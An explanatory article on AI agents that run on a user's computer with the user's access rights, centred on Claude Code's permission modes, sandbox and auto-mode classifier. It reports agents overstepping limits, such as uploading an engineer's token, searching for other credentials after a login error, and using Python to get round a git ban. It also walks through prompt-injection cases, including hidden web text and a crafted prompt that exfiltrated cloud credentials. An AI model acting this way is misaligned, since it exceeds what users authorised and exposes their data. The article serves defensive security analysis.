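# Workstation AI agents that run with the user's privileges: what they are, and the main examples

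## What a workstation AI agent is and whose authority it uses

A workstation AI agent is a program that runs on a person's own computer and carries out actions chosen by a language model, using that person's access rights. The person types a request in ordinary language. The program then opens files, runs commands, fetches web pages and sends messages, one step after another, until the model marks the job as finished. Vendors sell such programs as "local", "desktop" or "endpoint" agents.

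Software developers were the first to adopt workstation agents. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) dates the practical use of coding agents to autumn 2025, about nine months after chatbots became useful for writing code. *Agents on the Desktop* (Andrew Ng, 2026) describes a wider group of products with easier interfaces, which read and edit local files, handle messages and deliver scheduled work such as a daily news summary.

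The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, offers a working one: software that pursues a goal for its user by calling on tools outside itself. That covers a great deal of software on company servers as well. The narrower category of the workstation agent needs four conditions:

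1. The program runs on the user's device.
2. A model chooses the actions in a loop, and the result of each action feeds into the choice of the next.
3. The actions carry the user's access rights.
4. A single task can combine local files, the employer's systems and the web.

Only the model's choice of actions is new in a workstation AI agent. A word processor also runs on the device with its user's rights, and a short script can connect a spreadsheet to a web service, but a programmer decided in advance what each does with those rights. An agent's model chooses actions as it runs, so the user's access rights set the outer limit on what it can do.

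### How text becomes action

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model responds with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read the file at this location" or "run this command". The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

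Vyskočil and colleagues describe an ordinary programming case in which the agent writes code and runs the compiler. If the compiler reports an error, the agent sends the message to the model, which proposes a correction, and the agent tries again. The user no longer has to copy each error message back to the chatbot. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, but the agent is local because the harness runs on the user's machine and carries out its actions there.

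Some tools come with the harness, typically those for working with files and for using the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Through the shell, the agent can start almost any other program on the computer. Other tools are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a published standard for connecting agents to outside data and services. A small program called an MCP server makes a mail account, for example, available to the agent as a set of tools. Some agents can also operate applications through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, which is called computer use.

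Sources disagree somewhat about how far MCP itself restrains an agent. The Frontier Model Forum says the standard has controls that let users permit or restrict particular tools for each task, but that their security depends on how well developers implement them. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found no mechanism in the protocol for isolating running tools or controlling their privileges. Both can be true, because a harness may ask for permission before it uses a connection, while the connected program runs with whatever rights it already has.

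The harness, the software around the model, deserves as much attention as the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts installable agents with the programming libraries from which developers build their own. A developer who uses a library decides what privileges the finished program will hold, whereas an installable agent arrives complete and runs with the full privileges of whoever launches it. Its harness has separate components that assemble the text for the model, interpret the reply, pick the tool, write to memory and check permissions, and all of them run with those same privileges. An ordinary programming error in any of them can therefore affect anything the user's account can access, even if the model behaves perfectly.

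### Whose rights the commands carry

An operating system decides what a program may do based on the account it runs under. When someone signs in to Windows, the system creates an access token, an object that lists the account's identity, groups and privileges. Every process (a running program) acting for that user holds a copy, as Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains. On Linux, each process has numeric user and group IDs that the system uses to determine its permissions, and any process it starts inherits copies of those IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*.

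Suppose the model issues a tool call to delete a folder. The harness starts a shell, which starts the delete command, and both inherit the harness's identity. The operating system compares that identity with the folder's permissions, finds that the user may delete the folder, and lets the command proceed. It would make the same comparison if the user had typed the command, because the check doesn't include whether a person or a model decided on the deletion.

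This goes back to a design choice much older than AI agents. Most operating systems attach an access control list to each resource, naming those who may use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that these lists are hard to keep up to date if the names change constantly. Designers therefore list user accounts, which change slowly, and treat all of a user's programs alike. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no system based on access control lists that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has merely because of the account it runs under, without anyone having granted it for the task.

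Some operating systems can give a program fewer rights than its user has. Windows lets a program create a restricted token with some rights removed. macOS can deny one program access to the Documents folder, the camera or control of other applications even where the user has access, as BeyondTrust's *Using Endpoint Privilege Management with local AI agents* notes. Android and iOS go further by requiring an application to declare the permissions it needs and the user to grant them before it can use the data, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes. Without such measures, an agent's actions look like the user's. BeyondTrust sells software for limiting privileges, and acknowledges in its documentation that the product cannot distinguish an agent that stays within standard-user rights from normal user behaviour.

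A workstation AI agent has the rights of the user who runs it, so its access is usually not "system-level", though it is often described that way. The agent has administrator rights only if the user has them, and even then Windows withholds them at first. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, an administrator who signs in receives two tokens, one with administrative privileges and one without. Windows starts the desktop with the weaker token, and ordinary programs inherit it. A program that needs the stronger token has to trigger a prompt, which the user must approve.

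However, an agent launched from a terminal that the user has already opened as administrator also has administrator rights, as does everything the agent starts. Microsoft has also acknowledged that there were many ways around the prompt after the release of Windows 7. Even when an agent lacks administrator rights, that restriction mainly protects the operating system. The agent can still use the ordinary account's rights to reach the user's documents, mail and saved passwords, along with most of what an employer would fear losing.

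### Reach

An agent's rights on the device are only part of what it can affect. The files it can read may include keys to other systems, and the browser may already have an open session with the bank. The term reach covers all the files, accounts and systems that an agent could affect, whether or not the task needs them; the trade press says "blast radius". As a set:

**R = (D ∪ C ∪ S) \ B**

Here D is everything the user's account may do on the device. C is everything the agent could do with the credentials it can read, whether passwords, keys or access tokens. S is everything it could do through the signed-in sessions it can control. B is everything a sandbox blocks. A sandbox is a set of limits on files, network or processes that the operating system enforces regardless of the model's output. Each member of these sets is a pair of a resource and an operation, so reading a price list and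 overwriting it count separately.

C can easily be the largest term. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) shows how Microsoft's Defender security software maps a desktop assistant that it found linked to an Amazon cloud account. The assistant had no cloud permissions of its own, but through the account it could reach stored data, virtual machines, an encryption key and another AI agent. Credentials can also lead to other credentials. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes agents that may start an automated build-and-release process, which then runs with production credentials the agent never held. C has to include the access gained through such chains.

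For the same reason, a sandbox that hides one file containing a key removes from C everything the key would have opened. But a sandbox that covers only local files doesn't restrict what a remote service does when it receives a request with a valid token.

Browser cookies show why C and S need separate terms. A cookie can keep a person signed in to a website, and someone who copies it may be able to take over the session. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) explained that the Windows facility then guarding Chrome's cookies protected them from other users of the machine but not from malicious programs running as the signed-in user. Chrome therefore began to encrypt cookies so that a privileged service would release them only to Chrome. This removes the cookies from C for most other programs, including agents. S is unchanged, because an agent that operates Chrome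 by mouse and keyboard doesn't need the cookie.

An agent leaves most of its access unused in any given task. *TClone* (2026) found that an unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. Tasks such as browsing and coding used about a quarter of those calls and orders of magnitude fewer files, whether a human or an agent did the work.

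An agent may still use rights that its task does not require. Goel built a simple agent on the model GPT-5.1 and ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection. In a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent used the shell in 40% of the runs. In another, where secrets were stored in the settings that programs pass to the programs they start, it accessed them every time. The experiment was small and designed to bring out these failures, so the percentages cannot be applied to commercial products, but it suggests that a model will sometimes use a right simply because it is available.

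### What a permission prompt changes

Most agents can show the user a permission prompt, which displays a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Under an auto-approve setting, some or all actions run without a prompt. The details vary by product; Claude Code, for example, has layered permission rules. In every case, the prompt limits the actions the agent takes but does not change its reach, R.

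When Windows shows an administrator prompt, the program does not yet have the right it needs. Windows withholds the stronger access token until the user agrees, and by default it shows the prompt on a separate secure desktop that only Windows processes can access. An agent's prompt, by contrast, comes from the harness, which already has the right and waits for approval before using it. If the user clicks yes without reading or has switched on auto-approve, or if a bug in the harness runs the action before the check, there is no second barrier to stop the action.

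Rules about particular commands have the same weakness. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were barred from using git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, but used a Python script to perform the same functions. This was possible because the rule matched only the command's name and the agents still had permission to change the files.

Prompts can still be useful. Vyskočil and colleagues call step-by-step confirmation "certainly effective" if the user really checks each command. But they object that checking takes constant attention and cancels the benefit of an agent, so most developers will eventually choose "allow all". The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but also worries that prompts people click through create an illusion of oversight. Prompting only for rare, dangerous actions is probably more useful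 than prompting for every action.

### A sales report, step by step

An employee asks an agent on her laptop to write the quarterly sales report and email it to the head of sales. The sales figures are in a spreadsheet in her Documents folder, and the targets are in her team's folder on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared company documents. She also wants a sentence on how the market grew, which requires a web search. In this example, MCP servers connect the agent to SharePoint and her mail under her own sign-in, and there is no sandbox.

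The model first makes a tool call to read the spreadsheet. This call needs permission to read only that file, but the account it runs under could also have read every other document she keeps on the laptop, including any saved keys, and could have changed or deleted all of them, including the spreadsheet.

To get the targets, the harness passes a request to the SharePoint connection, which attaches the employee's access token. SharePoint checks that she may open the folder and returns its contents. The agent has read only one folder, but it could also read every other site she can open, which might include contracts or personnel files. If the token also permits writing, the agent could alter documents her colleagues depend on, and they would then share the work of repairing a mistake.

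The web search needs only the right to make outgoing network connections, but the same right would let the agent send data to any address on the internet. If the agent can control her browser, it could also act on every site where she is signed in. The search also brings text written by strangers into the conversation.

Finally, the agent emails the report to the head of sales, which requires only permission to send one message to one recipient. The same mail connection would also let the agent write to anyone inside or outside the company, delete several years of correspondence, or open password-reset messages that other services send to that mailbox. The report arrives under the employee's name, with nothing to show whether the employee or the agent sent it.

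The task needed four narrow permissions: read a file, read a folder, fetch public pages and send one message. Her laptop has no easy way to grant the agent only those four and withdraw them afterwards. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* proposes something similar, in which add-on skills declare the permissions they need and a harness enforces them at each tool call. It finds only limited versions of this in existing agents; IronClaw, for example, has four coarse permissions. The Frontier Model Forum lists permissions that last only for a single task as an open research problem, partly because recurring jobs would need new permission each time.

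### Instructions from strangers

Suppose a page in the web search contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to attach the company's customer list to any report they send and to copy in an outside address. The employee never sees it. The harness adds the page's text to the same stream of text as her request, and the model cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions and which are material to read. The model may ignore the hidden instruction. If it follows the instruction, it issues a correctly formed tool call, the harness executes the call, and the mail service accepts a valid request from a valid account.

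This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. (In direct prompt injection, the person at the keyboard types the hostile text.) The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the laptop's software. Measured success rates vary by model and attack.

The underlying problem has been called the "confused deputy" since the 1980s. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights for someone else's purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to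 overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority separate.

Hegelich and colleagues apply the story to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent last retrieved. The parallel is inexact because Hardy's compiler mixed two authorities, its own and its caller's, whereas a web page gives an agent no authority. The agent has only the user's authority and mixes two sources of instruction. The first patch to Hardy's system let the compiler state which of its authorities it was using for each file. That wouldn't help here, because an agent following injected instructions would truthfully state the user's authority every time.

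Hardy's preferred solution, which replaces names with capabilities, carries over better. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. An agent that held capabilities only for one spreadsheet, one folder and the address of the head of sales could still be misled by the poisoned page, but it could not reach a customer list stored elsewhere or write to an outside address.

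Another approach tries to keep instructions from different sources separate. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that converts the user's command into code in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from a web page cannot become a command unnoticed.

The operating system has difficulty detecting the attack itself, because sending the email with the customer list involves the same kinds of system calls as sending it without the list. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares control over system calls to a firewall that inspects network packets but cannot recognise a malicious database query inside them; the paper offers this as an intuition, not a proof. The operating system can, however, shrink R beforehand.

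Practitioners have a rule of thumb that shrinking an agent's authority is urgent when the agent can reach private data, takes in untrusted text, and can send information out. The Frontier Model Forum reports this rule under the name "lethal trifecta". One proposed safeguard is never to let an agent have all three, but the sales report needs all three, as does much office work. A milder restriction would let the agent send mail only to approved recipients, which stops the copy to the outsider. This leaves a smaller gap, because an agent can also leak data by requesting a web address that contains the data.

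### Where the category ends

Several familiar systems meet some of the four conditions and fail others.

| System | On the user's device | Model chooses actions in a loop | Uses the user's rights | Combines local files, employer's systems and web | Workstation agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chatbot | No | Sometimes | Only in services the user connects | No direct access to local files | No |
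| Coding agent in the provider's cloud | No | Yes | Only through credentials supplied to it | No direct access to local files | No |
| Server agent with its own service account | No | Yes | No, its own | No direct access to local files | No |
| Local model runner such as Ollama | Yes | No | Yes, like any program | No | No, but it can be part of one |
| Agent in a browser | Usually | Yes | Yes, in signed-in sessions | Local files only in part | Borderline |

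A system with a negative answer in the last column can still be unsafe. Goel's coding agent in a cloud container has keys in its settings and a connection to internal services, and injected text in a code repository could make the agent use both to harm their owner. Someone put those keys there, whereas an agent on a laptop has access to whatever has accumulated over years of use.

A server agent can also be dangerous because it has rights its user lacks. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that works under the company's credentials, so an employee can use it to obtain documents she could not open herself. A workstation agent is limited to its user's own rights. Ping Identity, which sells access-control software, makes the same distinction in its documentation page *What is Agent Privilege?*, between "workload" agents, which have their own identities, and "personal" agents such as Claude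 Code, which act for the user and have no independent credential.

Ollama meets the condition about the device because it runs language models on the user's own computer, but it only returns text. It becomes part of a workstation agent when a harness calls it. Ng's open-source agent OpenCoworker can use Ollama or a commercial model over the internet. The choice matters a good deal for privacy, because with a local model the user's data need not go to a model provider. With either model, what the agent can reach depends on where the harness runs and under which account.

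Browser agents are the hardest to classify. An agent that runs in the user's own browser can act in every signed-in session, so S may be very large even if D includes little more than downloads and files the user chooses to upload. If the agent can also open local files on its own, it meets all four conditions. An agent that drives a browser on the provider's servers meets at most three. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode that removes most of S by having the agent work without the user's credentials.

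Microsoft drew a working boundary of its own in June 2026, when Defender began to list AI agents on company computers. Shteinberg names four categories:

- coding agents in the terminal, such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI
- programming environments and extensions with agents built in, such as Cursor and Cline
- desktop assistants, such as ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop
- local AI runtimes and autonomous platforms, where OpenClaw, a personal agent, stands beside Ollama Desktop

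Defender also finds MCP servers. Its inventory is broader than the four conditions because it includes model runners and connectors that don't choose actions themselves. That is sensible for a security team, since these parts can become an agent as soon as someone connects them to a harness. The published categories do not mention browser agents. The terminal coding agents at the top of the list are the clearest examples of the category, since each has a model that decides which commands to run in a shell under a developer's account.

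## Claude Code: a coding agent in the developer's terminal

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. A developer usually starts it from a terminal in a project's folder and describes the work in ordinary language. Claude Code then reads the project, edits files and runs shell commands under the developer's account. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how developers supervise it, though most of these figures come from the company's own tests.

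### One bug fix, from request to commit

Suppose an online shop overcharges some customers by a cent when they use a discount code. A developer opens a terminal in the shop's repository, the folder that holds the code and its history. She asks Claude Code to find the bug, fix it and commit the change, which means recording it in that history.

Before the request reaches the model, the harness adds background, including notes from earlier sessions and CLAUDE.md, a file where developers write standing instructions for a project. The model then makes tool calls to search for the discount calculation and read the files around it. Everything the agent reads goes to Anthropic or another model provider, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that a sandbox doesn't change this.

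The agent's first shell command will probably run the project's tests, to see whether any catches the error. None does, so the agent writes a test that expects the correct total. The test fails, which confirms the bug. The agent changes the pricing function to round once at the end instead of once per item, then runs all the tests again. Two older tests now fail because they relied on the old rounding. The agent updates them, and the next run passes. It then uses git to review the changes and commit them. If the developer asked, it also pushes the commit to her team's shared server.

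In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) write that this cycle of running, failing and revising lets agents work through long tasks with little human help. "Vibe coding" is their term for describing software in plain language and leaving much of the programming to an AI system. Without the cycle, the agent could only suggest a fix, and the developer would have to check whether it worked.

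### Why a list of allowed commands is a weak limit

A coding agent has to run code that it has just written, which undermines any list of allowed commands. If the developer allows only the command that runs the tests, the agent can still edit the test files and then use that command to run whatever code it put in them.

Checking commands more carefully can't close this gap, because the harness can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor or control any other program the command starts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team (January 2026), gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system. Limits set there apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

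Many developers write very broad rules anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. The post adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same thing. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of users with rules.

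### Credentials within reach

The agent needs no secrets for the bug fix until it pushes the commit, but many are nearby. Every command inherits the shell's environment variables, named settings in which developers often keep access keys for online services. The home folder usually contains SSH keys, which sign the developer in to servers and code hosts, and may also hold a file of cloud credentials. NVIDIA notes that the project folder can also contain access tokens, often in a .env file.

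An agent may use these credentials even without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, it hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic uses the term "overeager" for behaviour in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved.

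An attacker can also trick the developer into giving the agent a malicious prompt. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt. It looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the user had entered the instruction, defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections work in this situation.

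### What remains after the session

The commit stays in the project's history, and any packages the agent installed stay on the machine. Claude Code also keeps a transcript of the session and may save notes to a memory folder for the project. If the developer chose "don't ask again" at a prompt, that choice stays too. Configuration files can define hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events, such as the start of a session.

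Later sessions read these files or run code from them. If an attacker gets an instruction into a memory file, the agent reads that instruction every time it starts, and Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more of their context. Hooks are a more direct risk because they run without the model having to call them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the developer had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, a developer copied someone else's repository to review it, and a hook in the repository's settings ran at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before it processes a project's configuration.

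Claude Code now treats many such files as protected paths, including git's internal folder, the scripts that a shell runs when it opens, package manager settings and the agent's own configuration. An ordinary rule that allows edits doesn't pre-approve writes to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the text notes in a project's memory folder are exempt unless the session starts in a restricted mode. This lets the agent take notes without interrupting the user, but it also leaves files that shape future sessions with less protection than hooks have.

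### The permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions run without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands inside the project | Changes the developer reviews afterwards |
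| Plan | Reading, and commands that a classifier approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Nearly everything, unless a classifier blocks it | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions the developer approved in advance; everything else fails | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

The classifier is a second model that reviews proposed actions. The harness enforces the modes, so a sentence in CLAUDE.md can influence what the model attempts but, according to Anthropic, not what Claude Code allows. Rules that deny an action apply in every mode. Even the bypass mode normally asks before running a command that would delete the user's home folder. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands, and the next section describes accidental deletions that have happened.

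New sessions started in Manual mode until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Administrators can still disable it. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present start in Manual mode, and any action that needs approval fails unless the script's author has arranged for it.

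This greatly changes the developer's role. Jha and colleagues divide coding tools into six levels of autonomy. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps as the agent works. At level 4, the person reviews only the finished result. With its default settings, Claude Code now starts close to level 4.

### The sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for shell commands, the company's first measure to reduce the number of permission prompts. Instead of approving each command, the developer sets boundaries within which commands run freely. The operating system enforces these boundaries through Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and they also apply to any program that a command starts. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks it prevented.

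The sandbox limits both files and network connections because each limit depends on the other. If commands could connect to any address, a hijacked agent could send out every key it can read. It could also escape the sandbox and regain network access if commands could change any file, since it could then alter the system. Network traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that checks each connection's destination.

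By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can write only inside the project folder and can't contact an internet domain until the user approves it, according to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. They can still read almost the whole computer, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, unless the user blocks the folders that hold them.

In the previous section's formula for reach, B contains most writes outside the project and all connections to unapproved domains, but not reading keys. A command that reads a key can do little harm with it unless it can contact the service that accepts the key or send the key elsewhere. But once the developer approves a cloud provider's domain, the agent can do anything there that her key allows. Hiding the credential folders is a simple way to prevent this when the task doesn't need them.

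The sandbox has further gaps:

- The developer has to turn it on with the command /sandbox. It doesn't run on native Windows, where Microsoft is working on its own approach, Execution Containers.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless a setting forbids this.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may propose to run it again outside. This normally requires approval, and administrators can disable it.
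- The proxy checks the name of the destination, but not the encrypted contents of the connection.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. To put all of them behind a single boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a separate sandbox program.

### How closely people check prompts

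In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. People may still be reading the prompts despite the high approval rate, since most proposed commands are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, though nothing dangerous ran when the others agreed. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

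The drop over the session is convincing evidence of fatigue. The low overall rate is harder to apply to everyday work because the testers used a special environment where none of their own projects were at risk. A developer who could lose a week of work might read more carefully.

Developers also grant more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study, says new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic puts the rate for experienced users at roughly twice that. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, which suggests that they have shifted to letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. This works only if they notice the problem in time, and a deletion or a leaked key may take only a second.

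Some developers turn off permission checks altogether. In Anthropic's data to June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. Any replacement for permission prompts therefore has to compete with no supervision as well as with careful review.

### Auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier handles approvals. Reading and ordinary edits inside the project go ahead without review, partly because developers can inspect and undo edits through git. Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, which checks whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

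The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about the actions that the first blocked. If it confirms the block, the main model receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

As Anthropic described the design in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent's claim that a deletion is safe nor hostile text on a web page can directly influence the classifier's decision. But the classifier then lacks context it may need. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the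 agent looked the job up or guessed. A separate program scans incoming text for injected instructions and warns the main model about them.

Auto mode also suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python command", because they would let the commands most able to cause damage skip the classifier.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
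| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first row gives the false-positive rate, and the other two give false-negative rates. The second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped, so it removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The most worrying figure, 17%, is about nine cases in a sample of 52, so the true rate could easily be near 10% or near 30%.

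In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it sometimes treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

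Anthropic has since given the classifier information about whether a destination is public or private, and whether a project contains uncommitted work before a command that might discard it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from the 52 overeager actions, so the 7% is not an update of the 17% figure.

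Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users had chosen their own modes, the two groups may have been doing different work.

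The figures support using auto mode in place of hurried approval of permission prompts. They provide less evidence about whether it can replace an attentive developer working on production systems, where Anthropic still recommends human review. Like a permission prompt, auto mode does not change what the agent can access.

### NVIDIA's required controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team assumes that an attacker may influence the agent through text it reads. The team considers three controls mandatory, and Claude Code provides part of each when its sandbox is on.

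| Required control | Reason | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Prevents data theft and remote control of the computer | Shell commands reach only approved domains |
| Block writes outside the project folder | Some files elsewhere run automatically or decide where data goes | Applies to shell commands; the built-in file tools follow permission rules |
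| Block all changes to the agent's configuration files | Hooks and MCP settings can start code outside the sandbox | Protected paths, but the user or the classifier can usually approve a change |

The difference is clearest in the third control. NVIDIA wants to prevent the agent from changing these files even with the user's approval, so that only a person can edit them, by hand. A malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository, and a tired user's approval is a poor safeguard.

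NVIDIA's guidance recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the project, perhaps because stolen data has to leave the machine before it is useful to an outsider. It also recommends keeping secrets away from the agent and using a virtual machine, so that a flaw in the sandbox's operating-system kernel doesn't expose the host. NVIDIA advises asking for approval every time an action would cross a boundary, because one approval shouldn't cover many later uses. To limit the number of prompts, it suggests letting the agent read and write ordinary files inside the project without approval.

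### Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are terminal agents of the same kind ("CLI" stands for command-line interface). *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares their features with those of Claude Code. All three can run shell commands, use MCP servers, keep notes between sessions and work inside a sandbox on the user's machine. The sandbox may be off when the agent starts. Claude Code receives full credit in the comparison even though its users have to enable the sandbox.

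Codex has permission modes that resemble Anthropic's, including Auto-review and the less restricted Full Access. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each in both products. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access.

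The results are better evidence about the models than about the permission modes. Even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Codex's Auto-review, by contrast, seems to have prevented most of the attacks that worked in Full Access. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review, which might perform differently.

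### What "ring 0" means

Li and colleagues also ask how well all three agents protect their own internal workings. Processors give the core of an operating system the highest privilege level, ring 0, and run ordinary programs at a lower one. The paper's title uses these levels as an analogy, since the three agents run as ordinary user processes with no more rights than their user.

The analogy applies inside the agent, which has no lower privilege level for text from untrusted sources. Permission prompts and sandboxes don't create one, because they restrict the agent as a whole.

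The researchers also checked current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had an equivalent. Sixty-five were missing, including limits on resource use and logs that the program being monitored can't alter. The remaining 40 either existed in a weaker or different form or were new to agents. The count gives every mechanism the same weight, and the researchers had to judge what qualifies as an equivalent. It also covers only protections inside the agent, so running an agent in a well-built container would make the user much safer without changing the score.

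The researchers then ran thirteen experiments on the three agents, covering 25 mechanisms for which documentation could not settle whether code enforced a limit. Sixteen results matched their analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from "missing" to "degraded", meaning some protection existed but was unreliable. They found that access checks sit in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so restricting one tool does not reliably restrict the agent. The experiments tested whether boundaries held, not how often an attack would succeed.

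Li and colleagues observe that a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls, and this applies to the classifier in auto mode. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, but the agent also writes the tool calls, and the classifier can't work without them. The classifier can still be useful, but it cannot be the kind of monitor that operating-system designers aim for, one that no program can bypass or tamper with and whose correctness they can verify.

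### How much access a coding agent should have

Developers have good reasons to want a coding agent to have broad access. An agent that can't run tests can't check its own work, and one without network access can't download the packages that many projects need. Sandboxes take effort to configure, and each new tool may require another exception. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the most active developers may have been the first to adopt the mode.

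Critics say that safeguards have not kept up with the access agents have. In a review of 142 studies, Jha and colleagues conclude that risks increase with an agent's authority, while most defences depend on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time. Li and colleagues want enforcement outside the model. Anthropic partly agrees. It has written that defences in the model will never be fully effective and can't be the only protection.

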